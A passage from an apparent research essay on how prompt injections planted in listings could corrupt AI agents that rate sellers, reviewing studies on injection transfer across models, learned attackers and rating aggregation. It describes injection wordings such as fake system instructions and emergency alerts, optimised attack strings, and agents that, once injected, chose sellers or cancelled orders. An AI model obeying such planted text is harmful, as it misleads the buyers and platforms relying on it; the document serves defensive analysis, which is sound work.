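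To test manipulation, the researchers put misleading text in a business's description. One version listed fake awards, such as a place in the Michelin guide. Another falsely claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two other versions were prompt injections. The basic one was written as if the business description had ended and a system instruction followed, telling customer agents always to choose this restaurant. The stronger one was written as an emergency alert that claimed named competitors were closed or under FBI investigation and told agents not to contact them. A control version had an honest description.

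The measure was the average number of payments that the manipulative business received, out of a possible three. The results split by model:

| Model behind the shopping agents | Effect of the manipulative descriptions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none, for any version |
| GPT-4.1 | Payments mostly stayed below 1 out of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar to GPT-4.1, but 1.6 out of 3 with the strong injection in the restaurant market |
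| GPT-4o | Injections often captured all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Injections often captured all the payments, and fake awards and invented customers also raised them |

Qwen3-14B also received few manipulated payments, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

The shoppers had different requests, but on the weak models all the money often went to the business with the planted text anyway. A high π and a high p would produce this pattern. On Sonnet 4.5 the same text had almost no effect, which suggests a π close to zero for these wordings. The researchers wrote the wordings in advance and didn't adapt them to each model, so a seller who tested against Sonnet 4.5 might have done better.

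Bansal and colleagues measured purchases in a market without ratings, which they list as a feature that others could add. As with the recommendations that Chen and colleagues studied, the agents made these choices before receiving anything, so the results are better evidence about ratings based on a seller's own documents than about ratings after a bad purchase. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scale is coarse because it has a maximum of three payments.

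Agents built on different models can also share a weakness. Every model in the study was biased toward the first proposal it received. Agents accepted that proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third.

### Text optimised against one model

A seller who can download a model's weights can use them to search automatically for text that fools the model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called M-Spoiler in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* The model was given harmful requests and had to label each one as harmful or safe. M-Spoiler adds a string of 20 exclamation marks to the request and changes the string in up to 500 steps, using the weights at each step to calculate which changes would make the answer "safe" more likely. During the search, the model also argues with a copy of itself that has instructions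 to disagree, so the string has to keep working despite the disagreement.

The researchers then had two agents debate and counted an attack as successful if both agreed that the request was safe. Without an attack, both agreed on this at most 2.5% of the time. The table gives the success rates in percent. In the middle column, the string came from a search on Qwen2, and one of the two agents always ran on Qwen2. In the last column, the string came from a search on the model named in that row, and both agents ran on that model.

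| Model | Qwen2's string, one agent on Qwen2 and one on this model | This model's own string, both agents on this model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 57.6 | 87.5 |
| Mistral | 20.1 | 100 |
| Guanaco | 15.3 | 97.9 |
| Vicuna | 7.6 | 79.8 |

When both agents ran on the model that the attack string came from, the attack nearly always worked, with a lowest success rate of about 80%. When the second agent ran on Vicuna, Qwen2's string succeeded in only 7.6% of trials. Llama 3 was an exception, since pairing it with Qwen2 gave almost no protection. In a larger test with one target agent and up to 100 agents on Llama 3, the attack became less successful as the group grew.

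These figures are hard to apply to ratings because the agents debated each other. In a mixed pair, an agent that the string fooled could persuade the other or be persuaded by it, whereas raters with different owners usually score without consulting each other. The 7.6% is therefore not the chance that Vicuna, working alone, would fall for the string. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and already old by 2025, and the search needs weights that a seller can't get for GPT, Claude or Gemini. Still, Liu and colleagues show how far an unhindered search against one model can push π and p together.

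### Hidden instructions at a real conference

In 2026 the organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper and recorded what hundreds of reviewers did with it. Some reviewers had agreed not to use a language model, and the organisers wanted to check that they complied (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The instruction, which a language model would read but a person would not see, told the model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion.

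The conference found the injected instruction's phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had promised not to use a language model. A person checked every case. These reviewers had also submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 of them as a result. Most of the reviewers presumably had no contact with one another, and each had a good reason to avoid being caught. The instruction still worked, even though the method was public for almost the whole review period.

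Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested the instruction on leading models from several families, and it worked more than 80% of the time on most of them. It then worked in the field, where people were using whatever model they liked.

The case is weaker evidence about scores, because the instruction asked for two harmless phrases, and a model may follow a request like that more readily than one to inflate a rating. Agarwal and colleagues don't report which models the reviewers used, so the results can't be split by model group. It is also unknown how many reviewers used a language model but avoided detection by rewording the review or removing the instruction, so the count of 795 can't be turned into a success rate.

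NeurIPS, which forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots, used the same kind of trap later in the year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the case of Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who sometimes converts papers into Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. He at first rejected a paper because he assumed its authors had planted the instruction, and changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the authors. A rating platform would also need to be sure who had planted text in a listing before punishing the seller.

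## When the same text also works on other models

In the twenty-rater example, twelve raters run on model A, five on B and three on C. Suppose a seller finds a text that each rater on A follows 80% of the time. If the other eight raters ignore it, the chance that at least 11 of the 20 give a false 5 is about 27%. If the text works equally well on B, the chance rises to 96%, and if it works equally well on all three models, to 99.7%.

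Using different base models protects a rating system only to the extent that text planted to manipulate one model fails on the others. Most experiments on this kind of transfer tested whether a text could push an agent into a harmful action, and a few measured scores directly.

### 2,679 attacks on every model

The largest test comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan, which published the results in March 2026. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios where agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A corrupted rating would almost always meet the second condition, because a user can't tell a false 5 from a real one by looking at it. In total, 8,648 attempts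 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks once each on all 13 models and two others. Four models that can't read images got a slightly smaller set. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model. These rates are higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. How well an attack transfers depends on which model it first worked on.

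| Model the attacks had already broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks often failed when the organisers repeated them on a model they had already broken. At least half worked a second time on the Claude and GPT models, about the same as on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL. So p, in the notation of the last section, can be well below 1 even for a text that has worked before, and a seller who sees one success may just have been lucky. The 44–81% should therefore be compared with the repeat rate on Opus 4.5, not with 100%. A text that broke Opus 4.5 may work about as reliably on a weaker model as on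 Opus itself.

Some attacks were close to a reusable template. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The organisers suspect that an attack which gets past strong safety training exploits something basic in how models follow instructions, and that simpler tricks also work on weaker models but fail on more robust ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same one-way transfer from more robust models to weaker ones.

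There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The top row is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew what the agent was doing, but a seller usually has neither advantage. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models.

### Why attacks on strong models transfer better

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found a similar asymmetry. They used copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, from the REAL test environment, and planted persuasive text where ordinary users can write. Each text came with a button or link, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked it. They tested six models on the same 630 combinations of task and text. GPT-5 clicked in 13% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%.

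Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

Part of this is arithmetic. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 80 of the 630 combinations and against DeepSeek-R1 in 273, and the published rates imply that 71 succeeded against both. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. When two models face the same attacks, the one that fails less often will look like the better source of transferable attacks, whatever the reason for its lower failure rate. For example, attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick only 17% of the time, but it also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so some of its resistance was probably a lack of ability. The attacks that worked on it still transferred to the other models 57–78% of the time.

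The overlap is much larger than chance, though. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell for 90% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, compared with about 20% if the models had failed independently. The wording may not fully explain this, since 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved a button rather than a link. Perhaps both models were prone to clicking buttons.

The Arena's participants aimed at particular models, so the same calculation doesn't apply exactly, but it probably explains some of the gap there too. Experiments on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse, show a similar pattern. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), templates found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter model 92% of the time within four tries, but templates from other models did much worse against a 120-billion-parameter model.

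### What a seller gains by breaking the strongest model

Whatever causes the asymmetry, an attacker who can break the strongest model in a pool of raters can probably corrupt many of the others too. Suppose C is the strongest of the three models and a seller has a text that works on it half the time. If the text works on A and B at the rates in the top row of the Arena table, it would corrupt between 9 and 15 of the 20 raters on average. This estimate uses rates for harmful actions, and the rates for corrupted scores could be different.

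Finding such a text is hard, but a seller needs to do it only once. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and around 60 succeeded.

Adding weaker models to a pool that runs mostly on a strong one is therefore a doubtful way to diversify it. Sellers can corrupt the raters on weaker models with simple, low-effort text, and those raters protect only partly against a seller who can already corrupt the strong model. Mixing models helps most when a seller can corrupt only the weaker ones and a minority of raters use them.

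### Text that works on only one model

Some planted text hardly transfers to other models, particularly strings that a program has optimised against one model's weights. M-Spoiler's strings, for example, transferred very unevenly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised strings against Qwen3-4B, some for a single task and others to work across tasks, and then tried them on seven other models.

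| Target | Single-task strings (%) | Cross-task strings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2 | Below 2 |

The strings kept a good part of their effect within the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on models outside it. The Arena's attacks were mostly written by people in ordinary language, which is probably the better choice for a seller who doesn't know which models the raters use.

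Text that works on one agent can also fail on another that uses the same model. *INFUSE* (2026) took attacks that had worked on coding agents in one piece of agent software and replayed them in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the model, task and text unchanged. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Some would have failed if repeated in the original software, as in the Arena, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the software matters. Al Masoud and colleagues cite a benchmark of AI judges in which changing only the prompt template changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Raters with different owners will differ in both software and prompt template, so a seller who tests a text in only one set-up may overestimate how many raters it will fool.

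### Transfer measured on scores

Several studies of AI reviewers have measured scores rather than actions. *SafeReview* (2026) found that hidden prompts raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33. The effect varied widely between models, and ratings from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose by 4.26 points. *SafeReview* collected four reviews of each paper. The attacks worked by making the four ratings more alike, while the written reviews stayed almost as varied as before, so a reader would have seen four different opinions that agreed on the score.

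Manipulation can transfer to other models without planted commands. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) changed only the presentation of papers, and the revised versions also got higher scores from reviewing models not used in the revision. Revisions written to suit ICLR's reviewing guidelines also raised scores when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed under NeurIPS or ICML guidelines.

Image changes optimised against one model's weights can transfer well to other models, even though the Qwen text strings did not. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) used one open model's weights to choose small changes to the figures in papers, and the altered figures inflated the scores of models it had not used. The gain was roughly a quarter smaller on models with 24 to 32 billion parameters than on models the size of the source (7 billion).

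Other findings favour a mix of models. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that reviewing models tend to score paraphrases higher when the same model wrote them. A seller who has GPT write its listing might therefore gain more from raters that run on GPT than from others. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found that some AI judges had opposite preferences in style, such as how an answer is formatted. A style that raises one judge's score may therefore lower another's.

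*Turning Bias into Bugs* found that when style attacks transferred between models, they transferred better in one direction than in the other. It suggests that models trained on an influential model's output pick up its preferences. If so, two models from different companies could share a weakness because one was trained on the other's output.

### Counting the attacks it takes to break a pool

Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called *distillation*. The practice is common. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues asked whether distillation leaves a pool of models with more weaknesses in common.

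Their measure, Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR), is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models in it:

SAR = k* / M

Here M is the number of models and k* is the smallest number of attacks needed to break a given share of them. A model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it. Suppose one attack breaks models A and B, another breaks C, and no single attack breaks all three. Then SAR is 2/3 for breaking all three models and 1/3 for breaking two of them. A low SAR means that a few attacks are enough to break many models.

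Nobody can check every possible attack, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate k* with a greedy procedure:

1. Search for one attack that breaks as many models in the pool as possible.
2. Set aside the models it broke, and search for a new attack on those that remain.
3. If a search breaks none of them, try to attack a single model, and drop that model if this fails too.
4. Stop once the attacks have broken the chosen share of the pool, and count them. If that never happens, SAR is 1.

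When the procedure reaches the chosen share, its count of attacks can be too high but never too low. If every search found the best possible attack, the count would be at most 1 + ln τ times the true number, where τ is the number of models to break. For breaking all eight models in a pool of eight, that factor is about 3.1. Real searches fall short of the best attack by an amount that can't be observed, so the counts are more useful for comparing pools than as exact numbers.

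Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested pools of open models on 100 harmful requests, before and after distillation. They trained the models first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from a Claude Opus model. The table gives the average number of attacks needed.

| Pool and target | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five providers, break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
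| The same eight, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama, break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| The same six, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The number fell in every case. Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered it more in the larger pool and Claude's lowered it more in the smaller one.

Distillation may make each model easier to break on its own, which would lower the count even if the models had no more in common. This seems to explain only part of the drop. In a third pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% after training on R1 outputs, while SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%. Training each model on a different teacher would show more clearly how much of the drop comes from sharing one.

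These experiments measured jailbreaks, not ratings. The attacker wrote the request and used the models' weights to find strings to add to it. SAR would also have to count differently to apply to ratings, because it treats all models equally. In the twenty-rater example, breaking model A alone corrupts a third of the models but up to 60% of the raters. The number of attacks would still matter to a seller, who can put several texts in one listing. The scam page that Unit 42 found contained 24 such texts.

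A platform cannot ensure a varied pool of models just by choosing from different companies. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, after correcting for chance. They also measured how different the models' writing was, based on how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. Agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the least different pairs and 0.086 for the most different. When they compared the meaning of the answers instead, they found almost no trend. The study covered ordinary mistakes, so it is an open question whether the same measure would predict which models fall for the same planted text.

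### Models that learn to write the attacks

The Arena's attackers were people, who may no longer be the strongest attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a replica of the Arena, compared with 13% for humans. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then sent its attack to the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

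Learned attacks can also transfer from small models. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained attackers on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and reused one fixed set of 100 injections on other models. The most successful attacker had a success rate of 91% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 90% on GPT-4o-mini and 75% on GPT-OSS-120B. Letting the target reason longer reduced the success rate on some models but increased it on Flash-Lite. Many raters may run on cheap models like these.

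The most recent evidence comes from Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, published in September. They trained a small open model to write injections and rewarded it for each one that worked. Training directly against GPT-5.6 Terra failed because no attempt worked, which left the attacker with no successes to learn from. So they trained it first against GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, and finally Terra. The attacker then succeeded against Terra in 18.3% of cases with one attempt and 45.0% with ten.

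The result depended heavily on the choice of steps. The attacker reached 87.5% against Luna within ten attempts when GPT-5-nano was the first target, but only 1.4% when GPT-4o-mini was.

Yin and colleagues then tested the Terra-trained attacker on six models that were not used in its training. For comparison, they also tested a standard fixed injection of the kind many older tests use.

| Target | Fixed injection (%) | Trained attacker, one attempt (%) | Trained attacker, within ten (%) |
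|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 71.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with a defence called SecOPD | 3.6 | 49.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 21.4 | 47.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 6.6 | 21.8 |

A 0% success rate for fixed injections is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The single-attempt column is closer to what one rater would face, and the last column shows what a seller gains by trying ten wordings in private. These tests again measured harmful actions, and the attacker had trained on software-development tasks. On shopping tasks it did worse against GPT-6 Luna, succeeding 2.4% of the time with one attempt and 15.0% within ten.

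These results also look worse for Terra than the 3.32% that OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's indirect attacks. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and a model's resistance to an attacker it was trained against may be weak evidence of its resistance to a different attacker.

Most of the models in this section have successors. All of the Arena's main targets and TRAP's models date from 2025, and newer releases have replaced the GPT, Claude and Gemini entries. GPT-6 has replaced GPT-5.6, which Yin and colleagues attacked in training. They tested no Claude model, so their results don't show whether a learned attacker would succeed against the family that held up best in the Arena.

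An attacker trained against one version of a model can still succeed against the next. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate within ten attempts to 82.3%. Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3 and reported that it resisted injections better. Without further training, the same attacker succeeded against the new version 73.9% of the time.

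## How averaging turns one injection into an apparent consensus

In the earlier example of twenty raters and a poor product, suppose the planted text works on every rater that runs on model A and on no others. Twelve raters give a 5 and the other eight give an honest 2. The mean is (12 × 5 + 8 × 2) / 20 = 3.8, instead of the 2 it would have been without the text. On a scale of 0 to 100, with each star worth 20 points, the text raises the product's score from 40 to 76.

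A buyer that looks up the product sees a decent average from 20 wallets with 20 different owners. If it also reads the individual ratings, it sees that opinions were split, which is not unusual. Xiong and colleagues found that ratings on Base, one of the networks that carry ERC-8004, cluster both at 100 and near zero.

The mean moves further when the text fools a larger share of raters. If fooled raters give a product 100 and the rest give it h, raising the mean to a target T requires fooling a share (T − h) / (100 − h) of all raters.

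| Honest score | Share of fooled raters needed to reach 75 | Share needed to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58% | 83% |
| 60 | 38% | 75% |
| 80 | Already there | 50% |

Model A accounts for 60% of the raters, so a text that works only on A raises the poor product's mean rating just past 75. To pass 90, the text must also work on model B, which brings the fooled share to 85% and the mean to 91. A mediocre product would reach the same mean with a smaller share of fooled raters.

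A seller could also try to get one very large rating, because the ERC-8004 contract sets no useful upper limit on the value. If 19 raters gave 40 and the injected text got the twentieth to submit 1,240, the mean would be 100. But a rating of 1,240 looks strange, and an explorer that ignores values above 100 would drop it. Twelve ratings of 100 would pass that filter and look like ordinary reviews from satisfied customers.

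Most agents have so few ratings that a seller can inflate an agent's score by fooling only a few raters. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many extra perfect ratings would raise each agent's mean to 90, assuming a cap of 100. On each of the three networks they studied, the median agent needed one, so a single fooled customer would be enough for at least half of the agents. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Fooling many raters at once matters for the minority of agents with many ratings, whose scores buyers have most reason to believe.

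### More ratings make the false score look more certain

Many reputation systems use the Beta formula instead of a plain mean. In its simplest form each rating is either positive or negative, and the score is

(positives + 1) / (ratings + 2)

The added 1 and 2 act like one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. A seller with no ratings therefore starts at 0.5, and early ratings can't push the score all the way to 0 or 1. The score is an estimate of the chance that the next purchase goes well.

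If a 5 counts as positive and a 2 as negative, the poor product has 12 positive ratings out of 20 and scores 13/22, or 0.59. Without the planted text it would have scored 1/22, or about 0.05.

The standard deviation of the Beta distribution measures the uncertainty in the score. With a = positives + 1 and b = negatives + 1, it is the square root of ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)). For 12 positives out of 20 this is about 0.10, so a range of two standard deviations either side of the score runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.80. A cautious buyer would conclude that the seller's true rate of positive ratings might well be below 50%.

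Suppose the product stays on sale until it has 200 ratings, with the same mix of models and the same text in the listing. It now has 120 positive ratings and a score of 121/202, or 0.60, which has hardly changed. But the standard deviation has dropped to about 0.03 and the range has narrowed to between 0.53 and 0.67, so the cautious buyer now has grounds to believe that the seller is better than a coin toss. The 108 new positive ratings are evidence only that the text still works on model A, but the formula counts them as evidence about the product.

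Cairn, the platform that Chard describes, uses a more careful version of this formula. Its design requires that a single observation have a limited effect, and the worst possible rating moves a new seller only from 0.5 to 0.458. But the limit applies to each rating separately, so a text that fools 12 raters can have that effect 12 times. Cairn also reports a confidence level next to the score. For n fresh ratings of full weight, the confidence level is n / (n + 3), which is 0.87 for 20 ratings and 0.985 for 200, whatever the raters have in common.

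Cairn's ratings lose half their weight every three days, so that old reports don't raise the score of a service that has got worse. This gives little protection while the injected text stays in the listing, because each new customer reads it. It can even help a seller who adds the text after a run of honest bad ratings, since those ratings lose 96% of their weight in about two weeks.

Chard and colleagues simulated raters who lie, collude or slander their competitors. The scores stayed accurate as long as most raters were honest, but failed abruptly once slanderers made up close to half. The simulation didn't include planted text, and the attackers had to supply their own dishonest raters. If a text can make honest raters inaccurate, an attacker can reach the same threshold without controlling any accounts. In the twenty-rater example, 60% of the raters are affected, which is already past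 that threshold.

Cairn's one safeguard aimed at injection is an instruction to AI raters to give the lowest score, 0, to any content that tries to give them orders, so a rater that spots an injection will penalize the seller. But rivals could exploit this rule, since Cairn rates websites and other data sources where strangers can write. If a rival posted an obvious injection in the comments of an honest site, every rater running on a model that detects injections might give that site a 0 at the same time. Nobody seems to have tried this.

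### Trusting the raters who agree

Some systems try to identify reliable raters by checking who agrees with the rest. This makes sense when mistakes are scattered, because a rater who often differs from everyone else is then probably careless. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard way of combining labels from people of unknown skill, takes roughly this approach. It estimates the right answers from the votes, uses them to calculate each person's likely error rate, re-estimates the answers giving more weight to people with lower error rates, and repeats.

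A simple rule of this kind gives each rater the weight 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between its rating and the current mean, then recalculates the mean with these weights and repeats. The table applies this rule to the twenty-rater example to show what happens when the majority is wrong for a shared reason.

| Step | Weight of a fooled rater | Weight of an honest rater | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
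| Plain mean | 1 | 1 | 3.80 |
| First round | 0.45 | 0.36 | 3.97 |
| Second round | 0.49 | 0.34 | 4.06 |
| Third round | 0.52 | 0.33 | 4.11 |
| After many rounds | 0.54 | 0.32 | 4.16 |

The starting mean of 3.8 is closer to the fooled raters' 5 than to the honest raters' 2, so the honest raters look slightly less reliable and lose weight. That moves the mean further from their ratings, and they lose more weight. By the end, the fooled raters hold 72% of the total weight, although they are only 60% of the raters.

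With a steeper rule the honest raters vanish altogether. If the weight is 1 / d², the score goes from 3.8 to 4.31, 4.83 and 4.99, and ends at 5. The same rule brings the score back down to 2 if the text fools only nine of the 20 raters. Eleven fooled raters are enough to send it to 5. So rules that reward agreement do help against an attack that reaches a minority, and they turn a bare majority into near unanimity. (The median, another common choice, also gives 5 when 12 of 20 raters do.)

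The problem gets worse if the system carries the weights over to the next product. In this example, a rater on model A would start with 1.7 times the weight of a rater on B or C, because it agreed with the group last time and the group was mostly other copies of A. *MiniRep* (2026), which studies debates among AI agents, describes a deliberate version of the problem. An agent answers honestly until it has a high reputation, then uses its extra weight to push through a wrong answer, so that three trusted agents may outvote seven others. Planted text can exploit the weights without any agent planning it, because raters on the most popular model gain influence by agreeing with each other, and a seller whose planted text works on that model benefits.

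### Paying raters to agree

Operators of open networks often want to pay raters for careful work but can't check each rating against the truth. One option is *peer prediction*, which pays raters according to how their reports compare with those of other raters. The assumption is that honest people who looked at the same thing will tend to report the same thing.

In the simplest version, a rater earns one unit whenever its rating matches that of another rater picked at random. If nobody has planted any text, all 20 raters give the product a 2 and each earns the unit. A lazy rater that enters a 5 instead earns nothing.

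Once the text has fooled the 12 raters on model A, each of them matches 11 of the other 19 raters and earns 0.58 on average. Each of the eight honest raters matches only seven and earns 0.37. If one of them switched to a 5, it would match 12 and earn 0.63. The owners of the honest raters don't know about the text and see only that their agents earn less than others, so an owner who tunes an agent for income will move it towards the false score. The text could therefore change the ratings of models that it never fooled.

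More elaborate payment rules correct for how often raters would agree by luck, but they work only if the raters have nothing in common except the item they rate. A planted text gives them something else in common. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) covers a related danger in networks where evaluators' scores determine both the consensus and the rewards. In its attack model, malicious evaluators shift the scores on purpose. Fooled evaluators would shift them in the same way, and under a pay-for-agreement rule they would earn more for it.

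### The effective number of raters

Statisticians have a standard way to correct for people who tend to answer alike, such as members of one household in a survey. Suppose there are n raters, each rater's error has the same variance, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent raters. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would produce an equally precise mean:

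effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, all n raters count as independent, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. For values in between, adding raters raises the effective number toward 1/ρ but never past it. With ρ at 0.39, a thousand raters count as fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

Several teams have measured this for AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain and colleagues compared pairs of answers using five small open models with two styles of prompt each, and then using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, is the closest to product ratings. It used seven model families with three prompts each to check, for 12,726 products, whether a product's description supported a claim about it, such as its colour.

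| Judges | Number | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges* panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain's open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain's three frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Scarinci's configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models came from different companies and were right more than 90% of the time, but they tended to make mistakes together. In the Amazon study, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, three prompts on one model count as about 1.5 independent judges, and three different models count as about 1.8.

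A low effective number makes agreement weaker evidence than it looks. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 sentence pairs and were right on 91% of them. Unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same skill would have been right practically every time. Hossain and colleagues found that, in up to 28% of their comparisons, treating every vote as separate evidence made one AI system look significantly better than another when a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference.

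Such panels can still be accurate. Scarinci and colleagues' majority vote matched the final labels 95% of the time, although this figure overstates the panel's accuracy, because the team accepted most labels without a human check whenever the panel agreed with them. Their audit is better evidence, since an expert reviewed 100 of the products on which all 21 judges had agreed and overturned none of those judgments. But checking a colour against a description is easier than most judgments about quality, and no one was trying to fool the judges.

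The number of votes a crowd of AI raters is worth also depends on what one measures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, calculated it in several ways for the same 32 judges on three sets of questions. The judges were worth about two votes when only right and wrong answers counted, 2.3 to 3.8 when the measure was how closely their mix of answers matched the mix people gave, and 4.2 to 6.5 when it was how varied their errors were.

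### What these figures mean for planted text

All of these measurements concern ordinary mistakes. They suggest that ratings from AI agents deserve less confidence than their number implies, even when everyone is honest. If ρ were 0.36, as in the Amazon study, 200 ratings would count as only about 2.8 independent ones. With 60% of ratings positive, the Beta formula would then give a standard deviation of 0.21 instead of 0.03. Real customers might share fewer errors than these judges did, because each customer rates its own purchase, while the judges all read identical material.

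For attacks, the effective number can mislead badly in either direction. In the earlier case, a text had a 30% chance of working on a model and, if it worked, an 80% chance of fooling each rater. By the formula, twenty raters on that model count as only 1.3 independent raters. Once the seller has a text that is sure to work, the formula gives the full 20, although the text fools 16 of them on average.

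This is because the formula measures how much the average would vary from one set of raters to another. A text that reliably fools 60% of the raters shifts the average away from the correct rating by about the same amount each time, and the formula doesn't measure that shift. Li, Yu and Li split a panel's error into the square of its average miss and the variation around that miss. Adding similar raters reduces only the variation. In the twenty-rater example, the average miss is 1.8 stars, and it would still be 1.8 stars with 20,000 raters in the same mix.

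Hossain and colleagues also found that concentrating errors in a small group of judges could lower the average correlation across the panel while making the majority's decisions worse. A planted text that works on one model family creates this kind of group.

Smarter weighting doesn't solve the problem either, at least for ordinary errors, because no formula can extract more information than the votes contain. In *Nine Judges*, the panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges of the same skill. Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

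### Why searches for fake accounts miss it

Checks for false agreement in rating systems mostly look for fake identities. Xiong and colleagues ran the largest such search on ERC-8004, covering every rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. A new wallet needs money for transaction fees, so they traced each reviewer's wallet back to whoever first funded it. They grouped wallets with the same root funder, even across networks, and counted the reviewers in these groups as coordinated Sybils.

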